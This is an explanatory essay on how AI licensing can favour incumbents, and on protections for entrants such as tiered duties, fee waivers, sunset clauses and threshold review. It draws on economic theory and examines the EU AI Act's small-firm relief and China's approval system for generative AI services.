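# Protecting New Entrants in AI Licensing: Tiered Duties, Fee Waivers, Expiry Dates and Threshold Review

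## How licensing can favour established firms, and what is meant to prevent it

Under AI licensing, a developer must get permission from a public authority before it may train, release or sell an AI system. Supporters want officials to be able to stop a dangerous model before anyone can use it. Critics reply that getting permission takes money and time, which the firms already leading the market can most easily spare. An entrant is a firm trying to join the market or grow into its top rank. Licensing favours established firms, or incumbents, when it takes up a larger share of entrants' resources than of theirs, or keeps entrants out altogether.

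Legislators can try to limit that effect with reduced fees, expiry dates, free compliance tools, duties that grow with a developer's size, and regular review of which firms a rule covers. Some of these already appear in AI law, while others have been used for longer in fields such as drug approval and banking, where researchers have measured the results.

### Licences and lighter duties

In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes that a licence both bars anyone without one from an activity and imposes responsibilities on whoever holds it. The English Parliament wanted both effects when it began to license alehouses in 1552 to control the disorder in them.

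Most AI rules impose duties on firms without barring them from the market. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, distinguish licensing from disclosure, registration and auditing. Disclosure rules require a developer to publish or report certain information. Registration requires it to enter itself or its model on an official list, and auditing requires an outside party to check its work against a standard. A firm that breaks one of these rules may be fined, but it did not need permission to start.

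In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe two kinds of licence that an authority could require. A deployment licence covers wide release, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. A development licence covers training and has fewer precedents, though US law does require a special certificate for test flights of experimental aircraft. The case for licensing training is that someone may steal or leak a model before release, and that a developer may use it internally for a long time. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate.

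AI rules generally impose duties without requiring prior permission. The main exception is China's approval system for public AI services. In California, New York and Illinois, laws on the most powerful models centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A federal executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

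Some members of Congress want to go further than the administration's voluntary scheme. The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) argues that the bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does, so the voluntary scheme may work more like a permit than its text implies. The Ban Superintelligence Act would apply earlier, requiring a permit to work on "advanced" AI, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).

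Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that licensing could burden developers with fewer resources and concentrate market power in a few companies, but adds that many of the same concerns apply to disclosure, registration and auditing. The choice among these instruments therefore matters less for competition than one might expect. All of them cost money to comply with, though licensing also makes firms wait for approval.

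### How a rule comes to favour incumbents

Part of the cost of obeying a rule, called the fixed compliance cost, is about the same for a small firm as for a large one. A developer has to read the law, write the safety plan, secure the model and pay the auditor whether it has fifty staff or fifty thousand. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe an actual company.

| Illustrative figures | Large developer | Small developer |
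|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Yearly compliance cost | $5 million (0.05% of budget) | $5 million (10% of budget) |
| Monthly spending | $833 million | $4.2 million |
| Six-month wait, priced at monthly spending | $5 billion (50% of budget) | $25 million (50% of budget) |

The compliance cost takes up 200 times as large a share of the small developer's budget. This is an extreme case, because a real company with more models and customers would also have more to document. Priced at monthly spending, the wait costs each developer half a year's budget. But the large developer's figure is surely too high, because it can still sell its older models and its staff have other work. If only a tenth of its spending depends on the model under review, the wait costs it $500 million, or 5% of its budget. A company with a single model has nothing else to sell while it waits,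 and may run out of investors' money before the review ends. The wait costs this small developer five times as much as the paperwork, so a legislature that subsidised only the paperwork would address the smaller part of the problem.

Incumbents can also gain from what a standard requires. Officials who write rules for a new technology depend on people who understand it, and many of those people work for the leading developers. If a standard describes the leading developers' current practice, meeting it costs them almost nothing, while an entrant with a cheaper or different method has to change that method or prove that it is equivalent.

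Familiarity with the regulator also favours established firms. R Street, a free-market think tank, points out that big firms have already paid the fixed cost of organising politically, while entrepreneurs who have not yet entered the market have hardly any voice in the process. The former FCC chairman saw a similar effect over time in broadcasting, where the industry gradually persuaded the authorities to drop many of the public obligations attached to its licences. The comparison is limited, as he partly concedes. Radio frequencies are scarce, so a licence for one station can shut out another, but an AI authority could license every applicant that passed its tests.

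### The economic theory

Economists had a general account of this problem long before AI. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation, and that it then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He started from the state's power to coerce, which no firm has. Firms may want cash from the state, but a subsidy attracts newcomers who share the money, while a barrier to entry keeps the gain among existing firms. Stigler therefore proposed that every industry with enough political power will seek to control entry, and that policy will often slow the growth of new firms as well.

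George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" gave striking examples of regulation keeping out new firms. The US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. In trucking, the number of licensed carriers in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, even though freight grew immensely. His statistical evidence was weaker. He tested whether an occupation's size and concentration in cities explained when each US state began to license it, but more than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant, as he acknowledged. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's faults.

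Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, offers a milder reading that seems more useful for AI. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his point that rules which do good on balance can still harm competition. For example, requiring proof that a drug is safe and effective protects patients, but many small innovators cannot easily afford to provide it.

Stigler's article includes a case in which regulation favoured small firms over large ones. When the US government handed out quotas for imported oil in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%. Stigler's explanation was that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. But those refiners already existed and could lobby. Relief for existing small firms may therefore be fairly easy to enact, while companies that have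 not yet been founded have no one to lobby for them.

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Salop and Scheffman worked out when a leading firm profits from a burden that falls on every firm. Raising a competitor's costs can be profitable immediately, whereas a firm that cuts prices to drive out a competitor loses money at once and hopes to recover it later. The leading firm can gain even if the competitor stays in business, because a rival with higher costs produces less and the leader can charge more or sell more. Salop and Scheffman observed that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm virtually nothing.

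Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. Suppose that a rule raises the leader's average cost by ΔAC and the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) by ΔMC. Let σ be the leader's market share, and let ε and εₛ measure how strongly buyers and the small firms respond to price. If the rule leaves demand unchanged, it pays for the leader when:

ΔAC < ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ)]

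The right-hand side is the rise in price that the leader can obtain without selling less. With a market share of one half, ε of 1 and εₛ of 2, it equals half of ΔMC. If a rule added $10 to the small firms' cost per unit, the leader could then support the rule and profit from it even if its own cost per unit also rose, as long as that rise was less than $5.

The formula concerns costs that rise with output. A yearly audit costs the same however much a firm sells, and it harms competition in a different way. If average costs rise enough, some small firms leave the market and others never enter. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, note that the traditional models dealt with variable costs, and they extend the idea of raising rivals' costs to fixed costs.

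Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal rules as a government economist in the 1970s and was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose the expensive ones. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors must shut for the day. Regulators have their own reason to go along, since a simple rule applied to everyone is easy to enforce and offers fewer chances to make a mistake. This preference for uniform rules also works against special terms for small firms.

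Yandle later added that bootleggers care about a rule's details more than its principle. They want limits on Sunday sales but would never back a limit on Sunday drinking. His best example, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required costly scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, even those burning low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal, because their cleaner competitors in the West lost much of their advantage.

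This account does not assume bad faith. The same person can fear a technology and profit from its regulation, and may not know which motive is stronger. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle conceded that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's 2023 call for a licensing agency might be altruistic and asked "who can know?" A rule can also be right even if some of its supporters are self-interested. Bootleggers' profits from Sunday closing laws, for example, are not evidence of whether those laws reduce drunkenness. But when members of a coalition stand to profit from a rule, there is good reason to read its details closely, especially how it treats firms that enter the market late.

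### Five protections

Tiered obligations increase in steps with a developer's size or the power of its models. The dividing line is often a compute threshold, meaning that a rule applies only above a set number of training calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Tiers can spare small firms both paperwork and delay. They can also create a threshold cliff, where duties rise suddenly once a firm crosses a line. This gives firms a reason to stay below the line, as some US banks have done near asset limits. If one more customer would trigger the $5 million compliance cost described above, the small developer might do better to turn that customer away.

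Many authorities fund their reviews through user fees, which a law can waive or reduce for small applicants. Governments can also subsidise compliance work, as Anderljung and colleagues suggest. Either taxpayers must cover the cost of this relief or other firms must pay higher fees.

A sunset clause makes a rule or power lapse on a set date unless legislators renew it. The rationale, drawn from Yandle's work, is that a rule produced by a hard-won political bargain has organised defenders, so it is hard to repeal even after it stops being useful. With an expiry date, those who want to keep the rule must win support for renewing it. However, established firms are well placed to lobby at every renewal, and a safety rule can lapse simply because legislators are deadlocked.

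Open compliance tooling is free software, tests and templates that a firm can use to show that it meets a rule. It reduces the fixed cost of compliance for every developer, and entrants gain most in proportion to their budgets. It helps only if the regulator accepts the results and someone keeps the tests current as models change.

Under threshold review, an authority must regularly reconsider which firms or models a rule covers. Compute is an imperfect guide to capability, because better data and algorithms can produce a strong model with fewer operations. A fixed compute threshold may therefore miss dangerous models, or cover ordinary ones as training at that scale becomes routine. The Ban Superintelligence Act would let the head of a new federal department adjust its threshold as technology advances. Such discretion keeps a rule current, but it also gives every large developer a reason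 to lobby.

### What an exemption leaves uncovered

Each exemption protects competition by leaving some activity outside the rule, but the harm a model can do does not depend on the size of its developer. Anderljung and colleagues collected examples of how quickly AI capabilities had spread. Within a week of Meta announcing its LLaMA language model in February 2023, users had posted the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on several websites. Stanford researchers then adapted LLaMA for less than $600 to try to recreate ChatGPT, although later work found that the method fell short of ChatGPT. The former FCC chairman compares the unlicensed use of open models to pirate radio.

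The case for exempting small developers is strongest while only very expensive training runs can produce the most dangerous capabilities, and it weakens as those capabilities get cheaper. Legislators must then choose whether to base their tiers on company size or on the model's power. Tiers based on size let a small firm with a dangerous model escape the stricter duties, while tiers based on power make that firm pay the full $5 million to meet them from a $50 million budget. Subsidies and free tools can reduce the firm's costs without exempting the model, though the firm must still wait for its licence.

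## The EU AI Act and its relief for smaller companies

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classifies AI by its use and by how powerful the underlying model is. It then makes some duties cheaper for smaller companies. In July 2026 the EU extended part of this relief to somewhat larger firms and postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Because those rules do not yet apply to anyone, people can judge the design only from its text, some theory and a few cost estimates.

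### Tiers by use and tiers by model

The Act bans a few uses of AI and regulates others as high-risk. High-risk systems include AI safety components in products such as lifts and toys, and AI for sensitive purposes such as education. A company that develops a high-risk system and markets it under its own name, called a provider, must document the system, train it on data of adequate quality and run a quality management system. Lighter rules apply to chatbots and to generators of synthetic media. Nathalie Smuha's introductory note, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, traces the chatbot rules to the risk of impersonation or deceit. Most other systems carry few or no obligations.

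A provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before selling a high-risk system. Some providers may carry out this check themselves. Others must use an approved outside assessor, called a notified body, and for them the procedure works much like a licence, including a wait for approval.

General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have separate tiers. Their providers must keep technical documentation (for which the EU offers a free form), inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers need only do the last two. If a model poses "systemic risk", the open-source exemption no longer applies, and the provider must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the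 model against theft and attack.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore use 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, and would exceed it if trained on 20% more text.

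### Contesting the line and moving it

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that its model will cross it. With the notification, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds these arguments insufficient, the extra duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. A provider can request a reassessment of such a designation after six months, but only with new reasons. The burden of proof lies with the developer throughout, and proving that a model poses no systemic risk may cost a small company as much as complying.

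The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. Raising the threshold would relieve developers catching up with the leaders, while lowering it could bring small firms with efficient models under the rules.

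This power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension. Under a usual sunset clause, it would lapse unless renewed. But the Act sets no specific date for reviewing the 10^25 threshold, which could become outdated if the Commission does nothing.

### Relief by company size

EU law defines small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) as firms with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. Small mid-caps (SMCs) are larger firms with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked, shows that the two classes get different relief from one article to the next.

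Article 62 requires lower conformity assessment fees for SMEs, in proportion to their size and market. It sets no amounts and does not mention SMCs. The discount also does not help a provider that assesses its own system, because that provider uses its own staff instead of paying an outside assessor.

Articles 57, 58 and 62 cover regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests a system under official supervision before selling it. Each EU country must have a sandbox running by August 2027, alone or jointly with other countries. SMEs enter free, apart from exceptional costs, and those with an office in the EU get priority. The authority must answer an application within three months. It may not fine a company that follows the agreed plan and official guidance in good faith, though the company remains liable for damage to others.

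At the end of a sandbox, the company receives a report that assessors must take into account to speed up the conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". This is the main measure for reducing small firms' waiting time. But time in a sandbox can delay a launch, so the benefit depends on how much faster the later assessment becomes.

The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may open a further sandbox at EU level with priority for both SMEs and SMCs. It would admit only systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those whose provider also made the underlying model and those inside very large online platforms. A start-up that builds on another company's model would usually need a national sandbox, where an SMC has no right to priority or free entry.

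Article 11 lets SMEs and SMCs use a simplified form for technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. Article 17 lets them fit their quality management system to the size of their organisation. Article 63 also lets SMEs simplify certain elements of that system, which only microenterprises (firms with fewer than ten staff) could do before 2026. SMEs with partner or linked enterprises do not qualify, so a start-up partly owned by a large company may be excluded. Article 63 does not exempt SMEs from the other requirements, including risk management and incident reporting.

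Article 99 caps fines for most breaches of the high-risk rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to SMEs. Since July 2026, the lower figure has also applied to SMCs, except for banned uses, where the cap is €35 million or 7%. Article 101 caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher, with no exception for small firms.

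| Illustrative provider | Yearly turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SME, high-risk system | €10 million | €300,000 | €300,000 | 3% |
| SMC, high-risk system | €100 million | €3 million | €3 million (€15 million before July 2026) | 3% |
| Large company, high-risk system | €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |
| SME, general-purpose model | €10 million | €300,000 | €15 million | 150% |

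Under the lower limit, the SME and the large company face the same maximum fine as a share of turnover. Authorities must consider a firm's size when they set the actual fine, but a small model developer could still, in theory, be fined up to one and a half times its yearly revenue.

The caps also create a threshold cliff. If size is measured by turnover alone, a firm that outgrew the SME class at €50 million used to see its maximum fine jump from €1.5 million to €15 million. The 2026 amendments moved the cliff to the top of the SMC class, at €150 million, and made it less steep, with the maximum now rising from €4.5 million to €15 million.

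### What the 2026 amendments changed

The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says in its recitals that compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late. It also says that small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs) tend to grow faster and innovate more than small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) but have similar administrative problems. Legislators also wanted firms to be able to outgrow the SME class without suddenly facing the rules for large enterprises.

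Rules for high-risk uses such as education now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendments came six days before the first original deadline, so companies that had prepared on time had already spent money on compliance.

The delay covers companies of every size, and it may help incumbents most. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. For uses such as education, the delay gives companies 16 more months to launch products under this exemption. An entrant that launches in 2028 must meet every requirement from the first day, while a competitor's older system may not have to. This advantage may be short-lived,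 though, because AI products change often.

The deadline for opening national sandboxes was also pushed back a year, to August 2027. If a sandbox opened on the day of the deadline, a company that applied that day might wait until November for an answer, a month before the first high-risk rules begin.

The amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) do not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the duties on general-purpose models and the 10^25 compute threshold. The Act's concession to small model developers is slight. Its codes of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, must take account of developers' size in their performance indicators and reporting commitments. In effect, the Act relies on the compute threshold to spare small developers the heaviest duties.

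The Act requires the Commission to report by August 2028 how many companies have entered the market since the Act began to apply, and how many of them are SMEs. But the product rules start on the day this report is due, and the other high-risk rules will be only eight months old. The first count will therefore provide little evidence of how either set of rules affects entry, and the next is not due until 2032.

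### What compliance may cost

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites earlier estimates that complying with the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs. These upper limits are equal only for a product that cost about €2.4 million to develop. For a product that cost €200,000, 17% is €34,000.

Researchers have argued over such estimates since the Act was a draft. In 2021 CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had helped the Commission estimate the costs, objected that critics were applying the 17% figure too widely. The figure applied only to high-risk systems at firms that did none of the required work already, and many firms do some of it.

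If the €400,000 figure is right for a company with a turnover of €10 million, compliance would cost it 4% of a year's revenue, against 0.004% for a company with €10 billion. That is more than the small company's maximum fine of €300,000, and the same holds for any SME with a turnover below about €13 million. Such a firm might lose less money by risking the fine, although authorities can also order a system off the market. The lower cap therefore protects small firms from ruin but somewhat weakens deterrence.

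### Duties on downstream firms

Many small companies adapt somebody else's model instead of training their own, so the division of duties between the model's developer and the company adapting it matters to them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this division mathematically. First, a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either firm or for both. A developer then decides how much to invest in the performance and safety of a general-purpose technology. Finally, a specialist, such as a company that serves hospitals, adapts the technology and may add more of both.

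Let r be the revenue from the finished product, δ the developer's share of it, and φ₀ and φ₁ the two firms' costs. Each firm then tries to maximise its own profit:

Developer: δr − φ₀  
Specialist: (1 − δ)r − φ₁

A simplified example that considers only safety shows how a rule can backfire. Suppose each unit of safety brings in 40 in revenue, which two firms split equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the number of units it adds. With no rule, each firm adds 10 units, because each further unit would cost it more than the 20 it earns from that unit.

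| Illustrative rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 10 | 20 | 300 | 300 |
| Specialist must reach 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 360 | 36 |
| Developer must reach 15, specialist 30 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 375 | 375 |

When only the specialist has to reach a safety level of 18, the developer knows that the specialist will make up any shortfall, so it stops investing in safety. The product ends up less safe than it was without the rule, and most of the specialist's profit disappears. When both firms have suitable minimums, neither can rely on the other to make the product safe, and both earn more.

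Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring can occur in every version of their model where costs are quadratic and the firms would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. It happens only when the minimum is no higher than the level the firms would have reached anyway, and never when the rule binds the developer alone. The result is theoretical, and the model reduces safety to a single number, which leaves out harms that only one of the firms can prevent.

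The AI Act puts duties on both model developers and the companies that build on their models. Below 10^25 FLOP, a model developer's duties are mostly documentation, while a company that builds a high-risk system on the model must meet the full safety requirements. This is closer to the row of the table in which the specialist's profit collapses. Lighter duties for small model developers may therefore leave more work for the small firms that build on their models.

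The amended Article 25 gives some help to downstream firms that turn an existing AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must give them documentation, information about known limitations and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A large supplier could put such a statement in its standard terms, and a small customer would have little power to negotiate it away.

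### Ways around the stricter tiers

Yew and colleagues list ways firms could use the Act's wording against its purpose. They limit the list to conduct that is lawful, defeats an aim of the Act and makes economic sense for the firm. Because the Act is new, most of their examples are predictions, supported by precedents from other fields. Chrysler, for instance, designed a car in 2001 so that it would count as a light truck under US environmental rules.

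A firm might first try to stay outside the Act's scope. It could put a human reviewer between the AI and the user and argue that a person made the decision. People tend to over-rely on AI advice, however, so adding a reviewer may do little to reduce the risk. The firm could also run the AI outside the EU and send only the output of ordinary software into the EU.

Exemptions are another way to avoid the Act's duties, and large firms may be better placed than small ones to use them. The Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research. A large company could gather talent and patents in a research unit, wait until competitors had left the field, and then accept the cost of compliance. It could also qualify for the open-source exemption by releasing a model that most others cannot afford to run, which would do little to help entrants.

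Other tactics would move a product into a category with lighter duties. To stay below 10^25 FLOP, a developer could distil a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it, or spread the training over so many devices that the total is hard to measure. The Commission can also designate models by their capabilities, which limits the benefit of these tactics if officials notice the model. A developer might respond by picking tests on which its model looks weak.

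Yew and colleagues recommend clearer technical standards and suggest that the EU consider requiring independent risk assessments. Both could close some of these gaps. But independent assessments would add to small firms' costs, which would make fee discounts more important.

### The small-business lobby and the case against further relief

Groups that speak for small companies want the EU to simplify its rules further. The European AI Forum (2025) names compliance burdens, fragmented rules and access to data among the problems holding back European AI companies. ACT | The App Association complains in its *Response to the EC consultation on the Digital Omnibus* that an SME may have to report the same incident to several regulators, in different languages and sometimes within 24 to 72 hours. A single place to report might solve that problem, and it would not weaken anyone's protection. Fee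 discounts and lower fines would not solve it.

In a letter to EU policymakers, members of ACT | The App Association (2026) wrote that policy changes quickly constrain small technology firms. This concern is in some tension with demands for more changes. The 2026 delay relieved companies that had not yet prepared but penalised those that had trusted the original timetable.

ACT says it represents thousands of app developers, but Apple supplied more than half of its funding, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in The Verge's *Apple quietly bankrolled a lobbying group for app developers*. ACT's positions are therefore weak evidence of what small firms would choose, though duplicate reporting may still be a real problem.

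Large companies also cite small companies' difficulties in their own lobbying. Meta (2026) drew on the experiences of European SMEs when it asked the EU to halt new digital legislation until it had reviewed and reformed the existing rules. Like Yandle's bootleggers, a large company could profit from a cause that others support for their own reasons, though in this case the cause is deregulation.

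*Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of multinational companies, reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules. SOMO objects that these companies are trying to weaken laws that protect the public. Its objection supports distinguishing relief that helps only small firms, such as free sandbox places for SMEs, from postponement or repeal, which also frees the largest companies from their duties.

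The other argument against further relief, which applies to any exemption by size, is that a small provider's system can do as much harm as a large one's. Simpler forms and shared reporting can still save small firms money without changing what a system must do. Once those savings have been made, further relief would have to loosen the safety requirements.

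## China's approval system for public AI services

Chinese officials have been deciding since August 2023 which chatbots and image generators may open to the public, while the EU's rules for high-risk AI do not apply yet. By the end of October 2026, Chinese officials had cleared 1,245 services through a full review and another 955 through a lighter one. Start-ups were among the first to pass. It is harder to tell how much the process burdens small firms, because the official counts cover only services that passed.

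### A filing that works as a licence

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023 (English copy in AGORA, 2023). The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

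Officials read that wording broadly, to cover more than news sites and social networks. Cui, Fan and colleagues warn in *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a Chinese guide to filing, that any service that informs the public or interacts with it may qualify. A test version open to the public counts too.

A generative AI service in China has to pass an official review before launch, so its "filing" works as a licence rather than a notification. Under older rules on recommendation algorithms, a provider files within ten working days after launch.

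Firms that skip the review risk having their product removed. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023) reports that two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps because they lacked permits. Cui and colleagues describe later cases in which officials were more lenient at first. Jiangsu province found 50 websites and 42 apps that had not completed the procedure and gave them a deadline to do so. Shanghai opened penalty cases against three websites only after they had restored AI functions that officials had told them to remove.

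Organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public are exempt. The April 2023 draft lacked this exemption. According to *平衡与发展* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), adding it greatly reduced the burden of developing models. In Anderljung and colleagues' terms, China requires a deployment licence but no development licence.

Despite their name, the Interim Measures have no expiry date and no date for review. China's economic planning agency said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on a general AI law, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The Measures stay in force by default until such a law takes effect.

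### Who decides, and how long it takes

An applicant starts with the CAC's office in its province. It submits an application form, a safety assessment report, a user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and test accounts. Guangdong asks for ten accounts with the service's safety filters and ten without.

The provincial office checks the documents and tests the service. If satisfied, it forwards the application to the national CAC, which brings in experts, consults the industry ministry and the police, and tests the service again. An applicant that fails the provincial review can revise and resubmit its application. If it fails the national review, it has to start again, according to the Guangzhou industry bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*.

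The Measures set no deadline for a decision. Cui and colleagues suggest allowing about five months for preparation, but this includes training and tuning the model, which a developer would have to do anyway. In Beijing, one-on-one guidance from officials cut the average filing time from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). For the small developer in the first section's example, which spends $4.2 million a month, waiting two months less could save up to $8.3 million, more than its $5 million compliance cost. But Beijing gives applicants unusual help, and an average for completed filings would leave out companies that gave up.

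### Building on a cleared model

A company can take a lighter route, registration, if its service calls a model that the CAC has already cleared and leaves that model unchanged. The local CAC office handles registration and does not require a safety assessment report. The company still needs a keyword list, test questions and test accounts, and officials still test the service.

This is a form of tiered obligation in which the tier depends on what a firm does to the model. The firm's size and the computing power behind the model don't affect the tier, so a large company can also use the lighter route. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because officials have already examined the model and a second full review would mostly repeat the first.

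The line also creates a threshold cliff. A start-up that fine-tunes a cleared model, for example by training it further on legal documents, needs a full filing of its own. Cui and colleagues say companies often get this wrong. A small firm may therefore leave the model unchanged and compete on price or design, even if a modified model would serve its customers better.

Registration also makes entrants dependent on suppliers whose models have already passed. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) required any service based on another company's model to use one on file with the authorities. Cui and colleagues warn against building on foreign open models that have no filing. Even Mercedes-Benz, whose assistant passed the full review in November 2025, used Skylark, a model from the Chinese video company Douyin, according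 to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). A supplier that also competes with its customers gains some power over them, though the growing number of cleared models gives customers more choice.

### A published standard with pass marks

Applicants can find out in advance what the reviewers will look for, because a national standard, in force since November 2025, defines 31 risks. Eight concern content that conflicts with "socialist core values", such as calls to overthrow the political system, and nine concern discrimination. Others include leaks of trade secrets, violations of privacy and grossly inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the standard into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*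 (2026).

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
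| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

To pass, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of 1,000 questions. It must also refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones. The permitted questions cover China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass just by making its model avoid politics. The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a developer cannot rely on a filter to meet it.

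The standard removes much of the guesswork for entrants, but it doesn't include ready-made questions. Each applicant has to assemble at least 10,000 keywords and three sets of questions: at least 2,000 about the risks, 500 that its model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It must update the keywords every week and the questions every month. These minimums are the same for a start-up as for Alibaba, so meeting them is a fixed compliance cost. A shared public question bank would reduce that cost, although developers could then train their models to pass the known questions.

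The 2024 document let companies with unusual methods use a different measure if they could prove it was equally safe.

Subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and other large companies helped draft the current standard, as did younger developers, including DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI. The younger developers' participation makes it less likely that the standard simply describes the largest companies' practice. But only small firms that already existed had a say, as with the small oil refiners in Stigler's article.

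The standards have also become harder to obtain. In April 2025, China issued two related standards, on data labelling and training data, which took effect that November. By 19 December, CSET had still not found a public copy of either final text, according to its *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025). A newcomer might therefore have only an old draft to work from, while a company that helped write such a standard would know what it requires.

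### Rewards for passing

Many local governments pay companies that complete the full filing. Cui and colleagues collected dozens of these schemes. Beijing's Economic-Technological Development Area pays a company 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000) for a newly filed model. Hangzhou pays up to 500,000 yuan, depending on what the company spent on testing and related work. Hangzhou's limit suggests that officials expect testing to cost some companies hundreds of thousands of yuan, though a survey of actual costs would be better evidence.

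A flat reward works much like a fee waiver and helps small firms most relative to their budgets. Other schemes help small firms less. Guangzhou's Tianhe district pays 10% of a company's research spending, up to 1 million yuan, so a company that spends 2 million yuan gets only 200,000. Qingdao subsidises computing costs only for general models with at least 100 billion parameters or industry models with at least 10 billion.

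All this money arrives after approval, so start-ups cannot use it to pay staff while they wait. Some governments also make filing a condition of other support. Beijing's Shijingshan district, for instance, covers up to 30% of the computing costs of filed models, capped at 10 million yuan. A company whose application stalls may lose a subsidy as well as sales.

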